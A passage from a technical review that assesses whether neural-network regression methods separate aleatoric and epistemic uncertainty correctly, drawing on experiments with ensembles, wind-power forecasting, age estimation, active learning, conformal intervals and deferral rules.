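On the handwritten digits of MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew, even though the larger ones were somewhat more accurate. On the photographs of CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. This made the ensembles worse than chance at recognising images from another dataset, because those images had lower epistemic uncertainty on average than CIFAR-10 images. Small networks trained on many images failed in the same way, so size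 alone can't explain the failure.

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network acts like an ensemble of smaller ones and averages away their differences internally. In a regression experiment that illustrates this averaging, he fitted small networks to four noisy points from a sine curve, grouped the networks into ten sub-ensembles, and measured the disagreement between the groups' average predictions. The disagreement shrank steadily as the groups grew from one network to 64.

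Disagreement between the group averages had to shrink, because the average of 64 independent networks has 1/64 of the variance of one. By the law of total variance, grouping the networks leaves their total disagreement unchanged and moves disagreement from between the groups to within them. The experiment therefore shows what would happen if wide networks were hidden ensembles, but it doesn't test whether they are, since every network in it has 64 hidden units.

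Kirsch's evidence about wider networks comes from classification. He reproduced the decline on MNIST, although detection of unfamiliar images improved slightly with width. He also extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network by switching off different sets of weights. Their disagreement was nearly as large as that of ten separately trained wide networks. This result fits the hypothesis, but Kirsch cautions that it doesn't prove it.

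He also offers a theoretical argument, which he calls speculative, that infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function under certain conditions, so their disagreement vanishes. One condition is that the random initial weights don't affect the trained networks' predictions. With the usual random initialization, however, very wide networks behave much like Young's linear model, which keeps its initial values wherever the data don't constrain them. Width alone therefore shouldn't eliminate disagreement far from the data.

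Neither paper measures how disagreement changes with width in a regression network, so it remains unclear whether the collapse occurs there. If widening a network reduces its procedural variance from 1 to 0.1, disagreement should fall accordingly, because the predictions depend less on the seed. But other errors, such as bias, may remain. If the squared bias is 4 at both widths, the expected excess risk of a single network, ignoring data variance, would fall only from 5 to 4.1, while the epistemic estimate would fall by 90%.

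## Do the two numbers separate in tests, and do they help?

An epistemic estimate that falls by 90% while the error barely changes would mislead anyone who relied on it, and most datasets give researchers no direct way to detect this. Yi and Bessa, for example, knew the true noise in only two of their five groups of datasets. Researchers therefore usually test a split indirectly, by changing the data in a way that should affect only one kind of uncertainty and checking which term changes.

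### Adding noise

Adding random noise to the measurements should raise the aleatoric term and leave the epistemic term roughly unchanged. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) reports this pattern for a network that predicts how insulation material degrades. As the noise increased from 2% to 4% to 6%, the aleatoric term rose steadily while the epistemic term stayed comparatively stable.

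*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* measures epistemic uncertainty by the covariance between a model's two answers to the same input. After ordinary training on single outcomes, the covariance peaked where the noise was highest, so it was measuring noise instead of epistemic uncertainty. After a modified training procedure, tripling the noise did not change the covariance.

However, the epistemic term should rise with the noise, because noisier outcomes carry less information about the mean. In the unknown-mean example with four observations, raising the noise variance from 4 to 16 raises the correct epistemic term from 0.5 to 0.8. With 100 observations, it rises from 0.038 to 0.138, almost in proportion to the noise variance.

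In classification, *Not Just How Much, But Where* scores separation by dividing the percentage rise in the epistemic term by the percentage rise in the aleatoric term. Zero counts as perfect separation, and anything above 0.3 as substantial contamination. If we apply the same ratio to the variances here, the exact Bayesian answer scores 0.2 with four observations and 0.86 with 100, so with 100 observations a correct split would count as substantially contaminated.

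### Adding data

More data of the same kind should lower the epistemic term and leave the aleatoric term unchanged. Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation*, tested this on the face photographs that each have many age guesses. The aleatoric variance stayed near 18 as they increased the training set from 5% to 100% of the images. With DropConnect, which resembles dropout but switches off individual weights, the epistemic value fell from 12.9 to 6.0. They conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty separate better in regression than in classification.

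That conclusion seems too broad. Their network learned the noise directly from the spread of the guesses, so training did not push its noise output to absorb errors in the mean. Most datasets don't provide a spread of guesses to learn from.

The epistemic values were also far too small. With all the data, DropConnect's mean absolute error was 8.3 years, which implies a mean squared error of at least 69. The network was predicting an average of about 38 guesses, which contains very little noise, so nearly all of that error was avoidable in principle. An epistemic variance of 6.0 accounts for less than a tenth of it. (The paper gives the unit as years. If 6.0 is a standard deviation, the variance is 36, still only about half.)

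### Records and inputs in wind power

Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, ran a more demanding version of the test. They predicted a wind turbine's output from its recent output and the wind speed, using ten-minute records from 2018 and training sets of 3,951 to 39,511 cases. The table shows the results for an ensemble of five networks. Power is expressed as a fraction of 3,600 kilowatts, and variances are in units of 0.0001.

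| Share of training data | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total variance divided by mean squared error | Outcomes inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 92.1% |
| 25% | 7.9 | 1.30 | 1.09 | 93.2% |
| 50% | 8.0 | 0.92 | 1.13 | 93.9% |
| 100% | 11.6 | 0.78 | 1.65 | 95.5% |

With more training data, the epistemic term fell overall, as it should, but the aleatoric term more than doubled. Longer training on the larger sets doesn't explain the rise. When Chen and colleagues trained on a smaller set and the full set with the same starting weights and number of updates, the aleatoric term was still higher with the full set in all five repetitions.

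The cause was memorisation. When the networks were trained on 10% of the records, further training roughly halved their error on those records and hardly changed it on the others, so the predicted variance came out too small. Adding more data corrected this but eventually made the variance too large, and the final total variance was 1.65 times the squared error.

In an earlier version of the paper, which used three years of hourly wind power from Great Britain, the aleatoric term instead fell as the training set grew. Chen and colleagues attribute this to underfitting. They say that networks trained on little data had not learned the relation, so the aleatoric term included the networks' own errors. Those ensembles trained for only 15 passes through the data, compared with a limit of 400 for the turbine. The aleatoric term can therefore rise or fall as data are added, depending on whether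 the network starts out overfitted or underfitted.

A falling epistemic term is weak evidence too. Chen and colleagues raised the training limit from 800 to 3,200 passes for a network trained by variational inference on 10% of the turbine records. With no new records, its epistemic variance fell by 98%, almost to the value it reached with all the data. The share of outcomes inside its 90% intervals dropped from 95.2% to 85.5%. Many experiments fix the number of passes, which gives larger datasets more updates, so researchers can mistake the effect of more training for the effect of more data.

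On synthetic data with a known noise curve and 500 training points, the ensemble's noise estimate had a root mean squared error of 3.70 under the ordinary Gaussian loss. Seitzer and colleagues' reweighted loss, with β = 0.5, reduced that error to 0.60. Across three methods and three settings of β, the epistemic term ranged from 0.43 to 2.8 times the actual squared error in the predicted mean.

Chen and colleagues also changed the inputs while keeping the records fixed. Extending the power history from 100 minutes to six hours made almost no difference. Adding wind speed cut the aleatoric term by 48% to 63%, depending on the method, which fits the view that aleatoric uncertainty depends on which variables are measured. The epistemic term fell for two methods and rose for DropConnect.

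### Moving to unfamiliar inputs

*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) is an early comparison of four methods on this test: dropout sampling, DropConnect, an ensemble of five networks, and Flipout, a form of variational inference. Each method used both the Gaussian loss and the reweighted loss. The outcomes came from the curve x sin x, with a noise variance proportional to x² + 1. The networks trained on 1,000 points with x between 0 and 10 and were tested on points with x between 10 and 15.

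The true noise variance more than doubles between 10 and 15, but the ensemble and Flipout predicted constant noise there. Dropout and DropConnect gave too much epistemic uncertainty inside the training range. Outside that range, the ensemble's epistemic term was small with the Gaussian loss and larger with the reweighted loss, so a change meant to improve the noise estimate also altered the epistemic estimate. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori conclude that the two terms interact during training and that ensembles separate them best overall, though for regression they judged this from plots of a single curve.

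Flipout produced zero epistemic uncertainty in their second experiment, which classified facial expressions. They attribute this to its strong variance reduction. But they had also disabled its prior, which may be the simpler explanation, because without a prior the loss has no term that keeps the weight distributions from narrowing to single values.

When Chen and colleagues repeated the regression experiment, the epistemic term rose beyond x = 10 for all three of their methods, but by very different amounts. With β = 1, the predicted noise was nearly constant even inside the training range, although the noise in the data grows there.

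Most uses need the epistemic term to rise on unfamiliar inputs, but that rise doesn't prove that the split is right. The usual score, the AUROC, depends only on how the inputs rank, so an epistemic variance that is 100 times too small everywhere scores as well as a correct one. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. By a classical theorem of statistics, the best possible detector is the ratio of the density of unfamiliar inputs to the density of familiar ones. That ratio doesn't involve the outcomes, so a method can detect unfamiliar inputs perfectly without estimating any error in its predictions.

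The test does reveal outright failures. When Foitos and colleagues applied their age models to a second set of faces, Flipout's mean absolute error rose from about 10 years to 30, while its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty both fell.

### Checking the correlation between the terms

If the aleatoric and epistemic terms rise and fall together across inputs, the second adds little to the first. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested nineteen methods on image classification. Twelve of them produce a second-order distribution, and the researchers used entropy to split its uncertainty into the two terms. The rank correlation between the terms was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the two terms capture the same thing in practice.

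Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because images that people find ambiguous are also rare in ImageNet's training set. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of no more than 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 when they paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with the output of a separate detector of unfamiliar images.

Regression papers, including the first version of Chen and colleagues' paper, cite these correlations as a general warning. The correlations may not hold for regression, because a classifier derives both terms from the same class probabilities, whereas a mean-variance network has a separate output for the noise.

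Paplhám and colleagues point out that a high correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic terms can also be correct. Suppose someone estimates three means from 100 observations each, with noise variances of 1, 4 and 9. The variances of the three averages are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, so the true terms have a rank correlation of 1. Random numbers in place of the epistemic term would have a correlation near zero with the aleatoric term but would give the user no information.

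Paplhám and colleagues propose checking instead whether weighted sums of the two estimates rank the inputs in the same order as weighted sums of the true uncertainties. This is a better test, but it requires repeated labels to approximate the true uncertainties. They ran it alongside other tests on fourteen methods, mostly in image classification. Some methods ranked near the top for one use and near the bottom for another, so whether a split is worth having depends on the use.

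### Choosing data to label

Active learning, in which a system chooses the inputs whose outcomes to measure next, is the use that most clearly calls for epistemic uncertainty. Separating it from noise can help only if the noise estimate varies between inputs. Otherwise, the total variance is the epistemic variance plus a constant, so both rank the inputs in the same order.

*Decoupled PFNs* (2026) makes the most direct comparison in regression. Its networks learn from simulated datasets in which the noise-free function is known, so they can predict uncertainty about the function separately from noise. On five real datasets, choosing points by epistemic variance gave better results than choosing by total variance. Across the paper's experiments, the advantage was largest where noise was high, and it was small on smooth, low-noise functions. However, the two variances came from differently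 trained networks, so the difference in training may account for part of the gain.

*Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* tests rules for selecting training data on datasets of video watching and taxi-style rides. The best rule added 10% or 20% of the aleatoric variance to the epistemic variance. On one video dataset, it reached a negative log-likelihood of 1.742 (lower is better), compared with 1.766 for the epistemic variance alone and 1.750 for random selection with 43% more data. The differences on the other two datasets were smaller. According to the paper, purely epistemic selection avoids noisy inputs, so the network never learns how noisy they are. The main comparison omits selection by total variance, the baseline that the split is supposed to improve on.

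For outcomes with several peaks, the choice of epistemic measure can matter a great deal. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* uses ensembles of eight networks, each of which predicts a mixture of Gaussians. The mutual information has no formula here, so the paper subtracts an upper bound on each network's entropy from a lower bound on the entropy of the averaged prediction:

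$$\text{score}(x) = H_{\text{lower}}(Y) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H_{\text{upper}}(Y \mid m)$$

The result can't exceed the true mutual information. The paper compares this score with epistemic variance on three synthetic problems, each starting from 100 labelled points and a pool of 50,000 candidates.

The largest difference was in a simulated chain of five particles. Each particle has two resting places, at −1 and 1, and random shocks sometimes knock it from one to the other. Two networks may predict the same average position for a particle but differ on whether it will end up near −1, near 1, or possibly either, and epistemic variance doesn't capture that difference. After 1,100 labels, the test negative log-likelihood was 71 with the mutual-information score, 122 with epistemic variance and 518 with random selection.

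On a problem about materials that can form different phases, the three results were much closer, at 1.99, 2.06 and 2.21. In the remaining problem, the outcome distribution has one peak in part of the input space and several elsewhere. Choices made by mutual information were concentrated on the boundary between these regions, while those made by variance were less concentrated there and gave worse results. Spreading the choices evenly over the inputs worked as well as mutual information on both of these problems, but far worse on the particle problem.

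The score has a bias that may contribute to its success. When all the networks make the same prediction, the mutual information is zero, but the score is −0.15 nats if that prediction consists of two equal Gaussians far apart and −0.85 nats if the two Gaussians coincide. The score therefore favours inputs with separate predicted peaks, even when the networks' predictions are identical. The paper also doesn't include a comparison with total uncertainty, so its results are evidence about which epistemic measure to use, not about whether the split is useful.

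In image classification, the value of epistemic uncertainty depends on how well it is estimated. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) uses a set-up in which the exact epistemic uncertainty is known, and choosing images by it improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as choosing by total entropy. When Hofman and colleagues used estimated values, total uncertainty did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty. Tolloso and colleagues found that, for molecules, choosing data by the aleatoric term worked at least as well as choosing by the epistemic one, which also suggests that the problem lies in the estimates.

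*JUCAL* recommends collecting more records if the epistemic term dominates and measuring more inputs if the aleatoric term does, provided there are promising inputs to add. The wind-power study supports this. With only past power as input, the epistemic term was under 4% of the ensemble's total, and adding wind speed cut the squared error by 76%. With wind speed included, ten times as many records cut the squared error by only 20%. The split didn't identify which input to add, and a longer power history didn't help. The comparison also overstates the benefit of wind speed, because the inputs included its value at the moment being predicted, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

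### Flagging unfamiliar inputs

In Fishkov and colleagues' regression experiments, the epistemic term detected unfamiliar inputs slightly better than the total did. A detector that ignores the outcomes may be a stronger competitor than the total. In Mucsányi and colleagues' image benchmark, the best detector measured how far an image's internal features lay from those of the training images. However, it was trained on the same kind and severity of image corruption used in the test, and it lost its lead at a different severity. Among the scores derived from ensembles and similar methods, the best were often not based on disagreement. Regression lacks a comparable test of epistemic variance against such detectors, so it isn't clear that someone who only wants a warning about unfamiliar inputs needs to separate the two terms.

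### Setting prediction intervals

A prediction interval has to cover the outcome, so its width depends on the total uncertainty, but the split can still help with calibration. Conformal prediction, a common calibration method, adjusts intervals on held-out data until they contain the required share of outcomes. Its standard guarantee is an average over all inputs, so 90% intervals can cover far fewer than 90% of outcomes in a rare region.

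Suppose a network predicts an aleatoric variance of 9 everywhere, with an epistemic variance of 1 on familiar inputs and 4 on unfamiliar ones. The actual squared errors average 13 and 25. If half the inputs are of each type, the best single multiplier for the total variance is about 1.65, which gives 16.5 and 21.5. The intervals are then too wide on familiar inputs and too narrow on unfamiliar ones. Multiplying only the epistemic variance by 4 gives the correct totals, 13 and 25.

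*CLEAR* (2025) builds intervals this way, using validation data to set a separate weight for each term. *CREDO* (2026) also uses both kinds of uncertainty and divides the width of each conformal interval between them, which shows a user why an interval is wide.

*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (Cabezas, 2025) illustrates a similar method with a simulation that has a sparse region between two dense ones. The method's intervals widened in the sparse region, as they should, and captured the epistemic uncertainty better than the standard methods did. But the sparse region was also the noisy one, so intervals that responded only to noise would have widened there too. A sparse region with little noise would make a cleaner test.

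Using the split in calibration therefore makes sense in principle, but the turbine study showed that an unadjusted sum of the two terms is not necessarily accurate.

### Deferring to a person

If handing a case over carries a fixed penalty, deferring is a form of abstention, and total uncertainty is again the right measure to use. For squared error, *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) derives the rule of predicting when the total variance is at most that penalty and deferring otherwise.

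*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that if the person's own error varies between cases, the best rule doesn't always defer where the model is most uncertain. Suppose the predicted lifetime of one bearing has an aleatoric variance of 9 and an epistemic variance of 1, and that of another has 2 and 4. An engineer knows the true mean lifetime of both but can't predict the noise. Consulting the engineer removes an expected squared error of 1 for the first bearing and 4 for the second. If a consultation is worthwhile only when it removes more than 2, the system should defer only on the second bearing, although the first has the higher total variance. If the engineer could instead inspect the bearings and learn exactly how long each will last, consulting about the first would remove more error.

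Paplhám and colleagues prove a result that covers the cases in between. If a user limits both the average error and the average avoidable error on the accepted cases, the best rule accepts an input when

$$(1-\lambda)\,A(x) + \lambda\,E(x) \le \tau$$

where A is the true noise, E is the true excess risk, τ is a threshold and λ lies between ½ and 1. The rule never gives noise more weight than avoidable error. At λ = ½ it ranks inputs by total uncertainty, and at λ = 1 by epistemic uncertainty alone.

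This is a good theoretical reason to keep the two numbers separate, but it assumes that both are correct. Regression experiments that defer to real experts and record the experts' errors would provide good evidence, but these are still missing.

### What to report beside the two numbers

A paper or system that gives an aleatoric and an epistemic value should also report:

- the inputs, the loss, the uncertainty measure, and the number of networks or samples
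- what new data or measurements the authors expect to reduce the epistemic term
- how they checked the noise estimate, for example with repeated measurements, or that they did not check it
- the total variance next to the squared error on held-out data, and the coverage of the intervals, separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs
- how both terms change with longer training on the same data, as well as with more data
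- how well total uncertainty alone performs on the same task.
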